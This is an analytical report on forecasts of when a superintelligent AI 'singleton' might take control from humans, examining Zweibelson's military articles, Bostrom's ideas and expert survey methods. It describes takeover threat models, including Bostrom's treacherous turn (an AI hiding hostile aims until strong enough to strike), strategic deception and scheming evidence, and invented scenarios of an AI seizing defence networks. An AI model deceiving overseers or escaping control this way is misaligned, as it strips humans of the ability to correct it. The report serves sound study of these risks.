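# Forecasts of when a superintelligent AI could take control from humans, and what they mean for military planning

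## What is a singleton, and how could one escape human control?

A singleton is a world order in which one decision-making agency holds the top position and nothing can challenge it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in the early 2000s, borrowing it from mathematics, where a singleton is a set with one member. People could in principle run a singleton, but most of the worry is about an artificial intelligence (AI) that takes the top position against its builders' wishes. Forecasts of when that could happen range from a year or two to centuries. The question has also reached military journals. In *The Singleton Paradox*, Zweibelson (2023) told officers that such systems were "decades if not centuries away" but that their profession should be debating them anyway.

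Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, first published in 2014, defines a singleton as a world order with, "at the highest level of decision-making, only one effective agency". His earlier paper, *What is a Singleton?* (2005), sets out two powers this agency must have. It must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and who gets which territory. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth, because they could threaten it.

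The agency in this definition could take many forms. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced. Zweibelson adds genetically modified and cybernetically enhanced humans. Bostrom says a moral code could also qualify, if its followers favour one another so consistently that everyone else finds it worthwhile to join. A singleton doesn't have to control everything. It could contain many independent people and groups with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions and be almost undetectable in daily life.

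A singleton could also be good, bad or neutral. It could solve coordination problems that rival powers cannot, such as arms races. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form one. He also warned that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". When a single state ruins itself today, competitors overtake it, neighbours intervene, its people leave, or its reformers copy somewhere better. Under a bad singleton there would be nowhere better to flee to or copy, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever.

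### What people confuse it with

A singleton is different from the technological singularity, a hypothetical moment when progress becomes too fast for people to follow or steer. The usual cause would be an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI of roughly human ability builds a better one, which builds a better one still. A singleton is a distribution of power that may or may not result from this process. According to LessWrong's entry *Singleton*, an AI that has gone through an intelligence explosion could form a singleton, but so could a world government with mind control and social surveillance, without any intelligence explosion.

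Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across a wide range of work. Definitions vary widely, so a date for AGI means little without its definition. But every definition describes a level of ability, so a dozen competing companies could all sell AGI without ruling anything.

Researchers who survey experts often avoid the label. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about "HLMI" (high-level or human-level machine intelligence) because they wanted a term that would not tie their questionnaire to one camp. They defined it as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Other surveys used the same initials but defined them differently. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) required machines to do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Grace,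 Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the forecasts. Grace and colleagues also asked about the "full automation of labour", when machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Respondents' even-odds date for this was about 70 years later than their date for machines doing every *task*, though the two events seem almost the same.

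A world full of powerful AIs is not necessarily a singleton. Bostrom's book covers such worlds in a chapter called "Multipolar Scenarios". A workable test, from the EA Forum entry on singletons, is whether the AIs together behave roughly like one coherent agent. Ten thousand copies of a model pursuing a shared goal might pass, but the same number of models working for rival firms and governments would not, even if people had lost track of what most of them were doing.

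Military discussion of AI tends to start with autonomous weapons. Even when a drone picks its own target, people have chosen the war and set the drone's limits. Zweibelson distinguishes such weapons, which extend what a human operator can do, from systems that could form strategy, conduct diplomacy and manage entire defence departments better than any person. Rules for autonomous weapons would do little to control those systems.

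### Superintelligence, and the US government's other use of the word

Wilks (2019) traces the idea of a machine that outthinks people to the statistician I. J. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" of 1965 and to a warning from Alan Turing in 1951. Turing expected people to feel humbled as a species even if they could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power "at strategic moments".

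Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence, now the usual one, is an intellect that far outperforms humans "in virtually all domains of interest". A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify, because the definition requires breadth.

Since September 2026, "super intelligence" has had a second, much looser meaning in Washington. President Donald Trump's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but not in statutes. According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations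 or decisions towards objectives that humans have set. That would seem to include spam filters. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition.

Usage is inconsistent for now. Giella found both terms on the State Department's and Energy Department's websites in early December, and California has ordered its agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, noted that some experts regard the new name as more aspirational than accurate. A Pentagon document about "super intelligence" may therefore concern ordinary software. This report uses "superintelligence" in Bostrom's sense and "AI" for the technology in general.

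### Five events, not one

For an AI singleton to end up ruling against its makers' wishes, five things have to happen:

1. Somebody builds human-level AI.
2. AI goes on from there to superintelligence.
3. One system gets far enough ahead to dominate every rival, human or machine.
4. That system has goals that conflict with its makers' goals.
5. It acts on those goals and succeeds.

The conflict of goals need not come late. It could be present from the start and do little harm until the system is strong.

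Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead over all rivals, in technology and other areas, that is sufficient for complete world domination. Whether anything in history comes close is disputed. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online reading group discussion of the idea, one participant offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men with better technology defeated millions. Others answered that disease accounted for much of the Spanish success and that local rebels joined the Spanish in large numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo thought the rebels strengthened the comparison. He suggested that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one side and somehow ending up in charge, more than like robots fighting humans.

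Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very capable system won't necessarily have decent aims and could want something its makers don't. This is an argument that conflict is possible, but it doesn't establish how likely conflict is. Even if their goals did conflict, people might still control the system if their safety measures were good enough, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*.

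A takeover requires all five events, so it can't be more likely by a given year than the first event, human-level AI. Its probability could be much lower. Yet people often quote a date for human-level AI as if it were a date for the takeover. Müller and Bostrom's survey is easy to misuse in this way. Its best-known result is a median date of 2040 for HLMI, and separate questions covered the step to superintelligence and whether the result would be good or bad for humanity. Citing the survey as evidence that "experts expect AI to take over in 2040" ignores the other four events, each of which has its own probability and may add its own delay.

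Humans can also lose control of AI without any singleton. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) collects definitions of "loss of control", several of which require much less. A consensus statement by scientists meeting in Shanghai in 2025 refers to "one or more" systems operating outside anyone's control, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose degrees of control even to AI far below superintelligence. Uuk and colleagues explain that this can also happen passively, when competition pushes institutions to delegate decisions to AI until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. The five-event route is the extreme case, so a low probability for it would not make milder losses of control unlikely.

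### The treacherous turn

Bostrom argues that an AI with bad goals might not misbehave while it is still weak enough to correct. In a passage of his book that appears online as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates better as it gets smarter, until it is strong enough to strike without warning. It need not have planned this from the beginning. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do that only by being useful and pleasant, so its performance in tests keeps improving. Then it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. It does this if nobody can stop it by then, and otherwise hides the idea and waits. Meanwhile, the developers have seen their systems behave more safely as they got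 smarter, so they naturally conclude that smarter systems are safer.

The argument is hard to test because a well-made AI would look the same in an evaluation as one waiting for a chance to take control. Researchers can still check whether models show the behaviour and abilities that the argument assumes. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for strategic deception "weakly plausible". Several experiments had caught models scheming or pretending to share their developers' aims, but in artificial set-ups where the models may have been matching patterns in the prompt. The evidence on situational awareness, which a model would need to know it was being tested, leaned slightly against models having it. These ratings describe the quality and direction of the evidence and are not probabilities. The models studied are also now well behind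 the most advanced ones.

### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast spreads probability over many years. In their 2012 and 2013 survey, Müller and Bostrom asked each respondent for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that HLMI would have arrived. The 50 per cent year is that person's median date, when they think HLMI is as likely as not to have arrived. Across the 170 people who replied, the middle answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The 2040 figure marks even odds and is not a prediction that HLMI would arrive in that year. The range from 2022 to 2075 shows how uncertain the respondents were about the timing.

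Pooling many people's answers adds a second choice, between the median and the mean. Suppose five forecasters give 50 per cent dates of 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2500. The median, the middle answer, is 2040. The mean is 2133, later than four of the five answers, because the fifth is so late. No answer could pull the mean equally far the other way, since nobody can forecast a date in the past. Müller and Bostrom's form accepted any year up to 5000, and the question that gave a median of 2040 gave a mean of 2081.

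Answers of "never" are harder to handle. In that survey 28 people, about one in six, said the chance of HLMI would never reach 90 per cent. The averages leave them out, which makes the group look more confident than it was. Grace and colleagues pooled their answers differently, by fitting a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, averaging the curves, and reporting the year in which the average crossed 50 per cent. This is reasonable, but the result is not quite the same as a median of individual dates.

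Respondents to both surveys also had to assume, when giving their dates for HLMI, that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption". A great-power war that wrecked the chip industry would be such a disruption, so the published dates leave out one of the possibilities a defence planner would most want to include.

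## Where did "decades if not centuries" come from?

The phrase "decades if not centuries away" comes from *The Singleton Paradox*, an article by Ben Zweibelson, a retired US Army infantry officer who directs the Strategic Innovation Group at US Space Command. The phrase doesn't specify a single defined event or a probability, and a forecast needs both. Zweibelson published a linked article, *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, in the same 2023 issue of a Marine Corps University journal. Together, the two articles contain at least seven statements about timing.

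### Seven dates for several events

| Zweibelson's wording | What he was dating | Rough date, counting from 2023 | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| "decades if not centuries away" | A superintelligent singleton, whether an AI, a genetically altered human or a cyborg | 2040s to 2220s or later | *The Singleton Paradox* |
| "less than a century" | The point at which these ideas might stop being fantastic | Before 2123 | *The Singleton Paradox* |
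| "nine decades away still" | The possible end of the present race to build such an AI | About 2113 | *The Singleton Paradox* |
| May not come in "the next decade or two" | Singletons, general AI and enhanced humans | Possibly after 2043 | *The Singleton Paradox* |
| "decades away, if ever possible" | AI that matches people at any task | 2040s or later, or never | *Whale Songs* |
| 2075–2100 | Superintelligent machines or transformed humans ruling over everyone else | As stated | *Whale Songs* |
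| "a half-century off" or "several centuries away" | A singleton AI that moves against its makers | About 2073, or the 2300s and beyond | *Whale Songs* |

These statements don't strictly contradict one another, because Zweibelson gave no probabilities and mostly wrote about what might happen. Someone who gave a small probability to every year from 2043 to 2400 could accept nearly all of them, but that forecast would be almost no use to a planner. The statements also concern different events. Only the last row gives dates for the event at issue here, an AI singleton acting against the people who built it, and those two dates are more than two centuries apart.

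The best-known phrase, "decades if not centuries", is also the broadest, covering AI, genetic engineering and brain implants together. Zweibelson described all three as areas of military research at a primitive stage, but they may progress at different speeds. A child with a redesigned genome would still take about two decades to grow up, while a computer program can be copied in minutes. Perhaps "decades" was meant for AI and "centuries" for the rest, but readers can't tell from the sentence.

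His diagrams suggest a much narrower range than his prose. One traces how people might go from making military decisions to merely being subject to them, and he placed its last stage, rule by a superintelligence, between 2075 and 2100. He captioned another, which shows all of humanity under a singleton's decisions, "2050–90 warfare?" He called the first diagram "largely hypothetical", but an officer who looked only at the diagrams would still expect a singleton to arrive this century, if at all.

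### The numbers credited to Bostrom

The only probabilities behind "decades if not centuries" are for human-level AI. In *The Singleton Paradox*, Zweibelson wrote that Bostrom, drawing on the latest research, put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10 per cent by 2030 and 90 per cent by 2100. He gave no endnote for the figures, and they don't match Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence*. The medians it reports, from Müller and Bostrom's survey, are 2022 for a 10 per cent chance and 2075 for a 90 per cent chance. These were the respondents' estimates, not Bostrom's own, and were about ten years old by 2023.

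An endnote in the companion article comes closer, with Zweibelson reporting a 10 per cent chance within the next decade, 50 per cent between 2040 and 2050, and 90 per cent between 2065 and 2093. The last two are ranges because the groups of experts surveyed gave different answers. He also repeated Bostrom's warning to treat such surveys with some caution. "The next decade" was a fair description when Bostrom's book came out in 2014, but by 2023 the 10 per cent date had already passed.

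Two articles in the same journal issue credit Bostrom with different sets of dates, and the main text of *The Singleton Paradox* gives the later set. Its 90 per cent date, 2100, is later than even the most cautious group's answer. It also leaves out the 50 per cent date, which is probably the figure a planner would most want, so the reader sees only 10 per cent by 2030 and 90 per cent by 2100, seventy years apart. The 50 per cent date was 2040 to 2050, or 17 to 27 years after publication.

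In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that the experts' median answers put too little probability on late dates. A 10 per cent chance of still having no human-level AI in 2075, or even in 2100, seemed too low to him. His view supports a long estimate better than anything Zweibelson cited, but it only adds probability to late dates. Bostrom still thought human-level AI had a fair chance of arriving by the middle of the century.

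### A designer's reassurance

Zweibelson's other authority was Adam Cutler, IBM's head of design for artificial intelligence. Under the heading "Our Robot Overlords Are Still Some Ways Off", Zweibelson wrote that Cutler had told military audiences many times that fears of extermination by machines were wildly overblown. The endnote lists a talk to special operations staff in Tampa in November 2019 and another at a US Space Command conference in May 2022.

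This is weak evidence about dates. By Zweibelson's account, Cutler based his reassurance on what AI could do at the time, which was to beat people at narrow tasks such as searching and calculating. Zweibelson reported no year from Cutler for anything broader. Cutler was also less reassuring than this summary suggests. In *Whale Songs*, Zweibelson described the same May 2022 conference, where someone asked Cutler what kept him up at night. Cutler told the story of two Facebook chatbots that programmers shut down because they had developed a language the programmers couldn't follow. He said developments like that "really do keep me up at night", and the audience laughed. Zweibelson thought the chatbot story might be overblown, but he concluded from the talk that general AI was far off and that officers should start working on its ethical questions now.

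Both talks also came before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Neither of the 2023 articles discusses large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Zweibelson's examples of AI were chess programs, Siri, Alexa and Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He pointed out that changing one rule of the quiz would have made Watson unable to play until its programmers rewrote the code. If systems that brittle were the state of the art, an AI able to run a defence department would look very far away. His view of AI as brittle probably explains his long dates better than the Bostrom figures do.

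He did warn that progress might be exponential, which would make the dates earlier, and he reminded readers of a newspaper that had scoffed at powered flight just before the Wright brothers flew.

### What he added for the steps after human-level AI

Zweibelson thought an AI that reached human level might quickly improve itself far beyond it, but he didn't say how quickly. His diagram in *Whale Songs* implies a gap of 20 to 35 years, which is hard to reconcile with "quickly". He matched one stage, 2040 to 2080, to the survey's dates for a 50 to 90 per cent chance of human-level AI, and the superintelligent stage runs from 2075 to 2100.

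He described possibilities for the later steps but gave no odds. He expected the first superintelligence to try to stop any rival from appearing, but he also imagined the United States, Israel and China all getting close to building one at the same time. He thought the first superintelligence's goals might be good for everyone, good only for the nation that built it, or evil by human standards. He was surest about containment, and doubted that lesser minds could build a prison that would hold a greater one. He said more research was needed on how a singleton would get from first existing to full control of a society.

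This makes "centuries" hard to derive from his own material. If human-level AI had a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, the chance of its taking longer than 77 years from 2023 would be only 10 per cent. If superintelligence follows quickly and can't be contained, the remaining steps add little delay. A hostile singleton might still never emerge, because rivals might keep one another in check or the machine's goals might be harmless. But that would be a reason to say "perhaps never" rather than "centuries away".

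Zweibelson could have made a better argument for centuries. *Whale Songs* considers several things that might hold AI back: a war fought with lesser AI that knocks civilisation into "a new Stone Age", a society that loses interest in general AI, or treaties and protest movements like those against nuclear weapons. The survey's dates don't account for such disruptions, so an analyst who thought a ruinous war likely would be right to move them later, possibly by a lot. Zweibelson discussed the disruptions but never used them to adjust the estimate.

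### The 2026 revision

Less than three years later, Zweibelson no longer spoke of centuries. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published on 12 February, Zweibelson (2026) expected AGI within "the next decade or less" and called 2027 to 2030 the crucial window. He added that if he was wrong by a decade or two, most people now alive would still see it happen. He thought the step from AGI to a singleton "might take less than a year". In 2023, his earliest date for a singleton turning on its makers had been about 2073. By his 2026 estimates, a singleton of some kind could exist by 2037, and perhaps before 2030.

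What he means by AGI has also changed. In 2023 he used "general AI" for a machine that could equal or exceed people at any task. He opens the 2026 article by treating AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, using Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Taken literally, that makes the revision even larger, since he now expects the stronger system within ten years. But he doesn't use this definition consistently. At one point he says AGI will follow soon after an AI writes a doctoral thesis as good as a person's, which is a much lower standard. And if AGI is already superintelligence, it isn't clear what progress the extra year is meant to cover.

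The new evidence is mostly writing from within the AI world:

- Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which Zweibelson cites more than any other recent work. It is his source for the step of under a year.
- Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested in October 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, supply the danger but no date. In a passage he quotes, they say nobody knows in what year a company will build a superhuman AI researcher.
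- A 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, supplies scenarios for how AGI might shift power between nations.
- The leading language models had scored 42 to 44 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of several thousand very hard questions from hundreds of fields.

Only Aschenbrenner and Amodei directly address timing. Both know the technology well, and both have worked at companies whose value depends on it advancing a long way. A test score measures what a model can do today. To get a date from it, Zweibelson would need to explain how fast scores are rising and what a perfect score would prove. He explains neither, and the newest expert survey he cites is still Müller and Bostrom's. He may well be right about the decade, but his article gives readers little way to check.

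The "less than a year" figure is even shakier. Aschenbrenner was writing about the step from AGI to superintelligence, and Zweibelson himself notes that Aschenbrenner never uses the word "singleton". A singleton can have no rival, yet elsewhere in the article Zweibelson imagines the United States reaching AGI in early 2028 with China three to six months behind. If the American system then took, say, nine months to become superintelligent, China would have its own AGI before that happened.

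The article opens and closes with invented scenarios, which also differ on timing. In the first, OpenAI announces a preliminary AGI in late 2026, and an American system takes over the country's defences three and a half years later, on 27 May 2030. In the second, several companies are close to something similar in early 2030, and the operators of a worldwide defence network are locked out of it that autumn. The dates are only illustrative, but planners would have to work within the gap between building the machine and losing control of it, and that gap shrinks from years in the first scenario to months in the second.

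As in 2023, Zweibelson expects a singleton, fears a treacherous turn, and wants officers to think about both before the machines exist. He cites his 2023 articles for those ideas but doesn't mention their forecast dates or explain why he dropped them. He now calls people in denial about where AI is heading "boomers", and he expects some of them to respond to him by predicting later dates. The earliest date in his range has moved by more than thirty years and his advice is almost the same, which suggests that his argument never depended much on the date.

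### Other officers, other dates

Zweibelson was not the first American officer to write about superintelligence, and others handled the question of timing quite differently. Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Sullivan's essay *A.I. & the Art of (Machine) War* appears in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. The site now shows a date of 30 August 2026 above it, but Sullivan almost certainly wrote it in 2017, since he was in the college's class of that year and refers to "Former President Obama" and the "recent report" of Obama's technology committee.

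Sullivan called superintelligent AI realistic but never said when to expect it. The closest he came was a projection that, if computing power kept growing exponentially, within thirty years (before 2047) one desktop computer would probably have more of it than all the human brains in history. He granted that a powerful computer isn't automatically an intelligent one, and that some observers doubted the growth would last. He also cited an informal 2008 survey at an Oxford conference on catastrophic risks, whose respondents ranked superintelligent AI among the most likely causes of human extinction over the next century, but that ranking doesn't show which decade is most dangerous. Sullivan relied instead on the consequences of being wrong, an argument that works without a date as long as the chance isn't negligible.

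Major Kyle Hopkins's *Singularity Race* (2022), a master's thesis at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, has AGI arriving by 2035 and superintelligence by 2040. These dates are decades earlier than most of those Zweibelson published the following year, but they are assumptions rather than forecasts. Hopkins chose them, along with the rest of his scenario, to create the greatest risk and so expose the most weaknesses in American defences. He may have picked 2040 partly because it is the horizon of *Global Trends 2040*, the US intelligence report from which he took his picture of the future world. The thesis represents a student's views and not those of the Defense Department.

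His scenario also does not include a takeover by AI. Hopkins assumed that an adversary of the United States, most likely China, would build the superintelligence first, keep it to itself and control it completely, and that the machine would have no aims of its own. Of the five events, he dated the first two, assigned the third to a foreign government and ruled out the rest. He also allowed just five years between AGI and superintelligence, although by his own account the experts in Müller and Bostrom's survey were confident only that the step would take thirty years or less.

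Hopkins did think the date mattered. He wrote that a technology several centuries off "is not worth studying now", because too many unknowns lie in between for anyone to prepare usefully, and he devoted most of his literature review to whether superintelligence could come sooner. By contrast, Zweibelson wrote a year later that armed forces should be giving a hostile singleton deep consideration today, whether it was half a century or several centuries away.

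## What do expert surveys and crowd forecasts say?

Zweibelson and Hopkins both took their expert dates from the survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, which gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. Larger and newer surveys mostly give a later date for the same odds, while crowd forecasts give an earlier one. The surveys also differ from one another by decades, sometimes even when the same researchers ask almost the same question in the same month. They cover the arrival of human-level AI, the first of the five events, and a few also cover the step after it, but none covers the date of an AI takeover.

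### Who answered in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom emailed a short online questionnaire to four groups. The first was people who had attended a Thessaloniki conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most of them did no technical work, and many doubted big claims about progress. The second was people who had attended conferences on AGI in Oxford. Most of them did technical work and wanted AI research to return to building general intelligence. The other two groups were a Greek association of published AI researchers and the hundred most-cited living authors in AI. Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31 per cent) replied.

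| Group | Replied | Even odds of HLMI by (median) | 90% chance of HLMI by (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thessaloniki conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% |
| Oxford AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |
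| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% |

The Oxford group strongly influenced the widely quoted median of 2040. It supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and its members had chosen to spend several days at a conference on AGI. The median in each of the other three groups was 2048 or 2050. Müller and Bostrom summarised the result as even odds "around 2040-2050", which is fairer than the single year.

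People who thought the whole subject was confused may not have replied to Müller and Bostrom's survey. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and lifelong critic of AI who had given a keynote talk in Thessaloniki, declined to take part and let them publish his reasons. He wrote that talk of imminent superintelligence showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 randomly chosen people who had not replied, and three answered. Two gave dates earlier than their group's median and one gave a later date, but three answers are too few to show whether the people who didn't reply held different views.

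The respondents' views on research methods are also dated. Asked which lines of research would contribute most to HLMI, 48 per cent selected cognitive science and 40 per cent selected artificial neural networks, the technique behind all of today's leading systems.

Even so, these dates were early by the field's standards a few years before. Müller and Bostrom also published votes from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, held for the fiftieth anniversary of the meeting that gave AI its name. The organisers had asked when, at the earliest, machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41 per cent chose "more than 50 years" and another 41 per cent chose "never", so an officer who asked a room of AI researchers that year could easily have been told "decades if not centuries".

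### Why the mean is 2081 and the median 2040

Across all respondents, the median year given for a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2040, and the mean was 2081. For a 90 per cent chance, the median was 2075 and the mean was 2183.

A group of just ten people could produce the first pair of figures exactly. If nine answer 2040 and one answers 2450, the median is 2040, but the one late answer raises the mean to 2081. Among the 26 Greek respondents, a single answer of 5000, the latest year the form accepted, would have added more than a century to the group's mean.

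In this survey, the experts' median date for a 90 per cent chance of human-level AI was 2075. The mean was 2183, which is 160 years after Zweibelson's article, so someone could cite it to defend "centuries". But the mean is that late mainly because a few experts gave very distant dates.

Both figures leave out the people who answered "never", who numbered 2 at the 10 per cent mark, 7 at the 50 per cent mark and 28 at the 90 per cent mark. A median could have included them, because "never" can be ranked after every date. Including the 7 would probably barely change the 2040 figure, but including the 28 would have a larger effect, because the middle of all 170 answers would then fall about 60 per cent of the way through the 142 that named a year, counting from earliest to latest. The group's real median for a 90 per cent chance was therefore probably somewhat later than 2075.

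### What the same people expected after human-level AI

Müller and Bostrom also asked respondents how likely it was that, once HLMI existed, machines would "greatly surpass" every human in most professions. The median answer was 10 per cent within two years of HLMI and 75 per cent within thirty. The mean for thirty years was lower, at 62 per cent, because some respondents gave much lower probabilities and nobody could answer above 100 per cent to offset them.

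The most-cited authors gave the lowest probabilities, at 5 per cent within two years and 50 per cent within thirty. Adding thirty years to 2040 to get "superintelligence by 2070" would misuse the figures, because it would combine two medians from people who disagreed about both steps and hide that the most-cited group gave the second step only an even chance within thirty years.

Respondents put the chance of HLMI turning out bad or extremely bad for humanity at 31 per cent on average. The two conference groups gave 18 and 24 per cent to the worst option, an existential catastrophe, while the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors gave it 6 and 8 per cent. A bad outcome could just as easily come from misuse or war as from a machine with its own aims, so these figures aren't estimates of the chance of a hostile singleton. An older poll addressed that risk more directly. In the early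 1970s the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported asking 67 computer scientists about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered thought it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

### The largest survey, and its two very different dates

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues conducted what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. They contacted people who had recently published at six leading venues for AI research, offered payment for replies, and heard from 2,778 people, or 15 per cent of those contacted. An academic journal published the results in October 2025, but they describe what researchers thought two years earlier, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT.

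Grace and colleagues kept their survey short by putting most questions to only some of the participants. They defined HLMI strictly, as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The 1,714 participants who estimated when it would arrive gave it a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. The 774 who estimated when all labour would be automated gave a 10 per cent chance by 2037 and a 50 per cent chance by 2116.

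These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, people should not be better at any occupation. Full automation should come at the same time as HLMI or a little earlier, but respondents put it 69 years later. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so it isn't a fluke of one sample.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but the two questions differ in ways that might matter:

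- Respondents who dated full automation first had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then to think of an occupation likely to be among the last to go. That probably put the hardest cases in their minds.
- Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The later date may include some allowance for wars and slumps.
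- The word "occupation" may bring to mind licensing, trade unions and customers who prefer a human, although the question told people to consider whether automation was feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) makes the last explanation more plausible. It describes full automation of labour as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability, although respondents were told to ignore deployment. If specialists who study forecasts read the question that way, some AI researchers probably did too.

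A dangerous AI could arrive before either date, because both definitions cover every kind of human work, including plumbing and nursing. An AI could in principle become better than its makers at planning, persuasion and hacking while still being very bad at plumbing.

### How the form of the question moves the answer

Grace and colleagues tested whether the way they asked about HLMI changed the answers. They asked half the participants in how many years the chance of HLMI would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. They asked the other half how likely HLMI was within fixed periods, typically 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's answers implied a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2040, 17 years ahead, and the second group's implied the same chance by 2057, 34 years ahead. People with settled views would have given consistent answers to both questions. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups'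 answers. Asking about fixed periods also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Respondents also estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 years to reach human level, or about 2042. The survey therefore produced dates of 2040, 2042, 2057 and 2116 for roughly the same achievement, depending on how the question was asked.

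Grace and colleagues average all respondents' probability curves, which also affects the pooled date. Suppose 30 per cent of respondents see almost no chance of HLMI before 2100. The average can then reach 50 per cent before 2100 only if the other respondents put the chance at about 71 per cent on average. A minority of strong sceptics can therefore push the pooled date well past the date that most respondents would give. Averaging is defensible, since the sceptics might be right, but readers tend to take "researchers say 2047" as the view of a typical researcher.

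Only 7.6 per cent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. They know a great deal about how current systems work, which helps with forecasting but doesn't by itself make them good at it.

### How far the dates moved

Grace and colleagues had asked the same two questions before:

| Survey year | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labour |
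|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. The date for full automation moved 48 years earlier over the same short period. The 2023 survey covered six venues, up from two in the previous survey, but respondents from the original two gave much the same answers as the others, so the change of sample doesn't explain the shift. The most obvious possible explanation is the release of ChatGPT.

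Forecasts moved much less for nearer and more concrete achievements. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 specific tasks in both years, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and the expected dates came forward by one year on average. A forecast that can move 48 years in fourteen months is a poor basis for planning a weapons programme that takes twenty years, although the direction of the movement may still be informative. Sarma and colleagues found the same shift towards earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, which together are better evidence than any one of them alone.

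The 2023 survey also included questions related to a takeover, but none about when one might happen. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60 per cent chance within thirty. Of the 661 people asked how likely it was that human failure to control advanced AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, about half said at least 10 per cent. Respondents were also asked about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. The median respondent thought only one of them, "take actions to attain power", was less likely than not.

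### Dates from 2026

A newer set of expert dates comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, alongside "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked them about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

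- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system existed. If that did happen, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median date of 2047.

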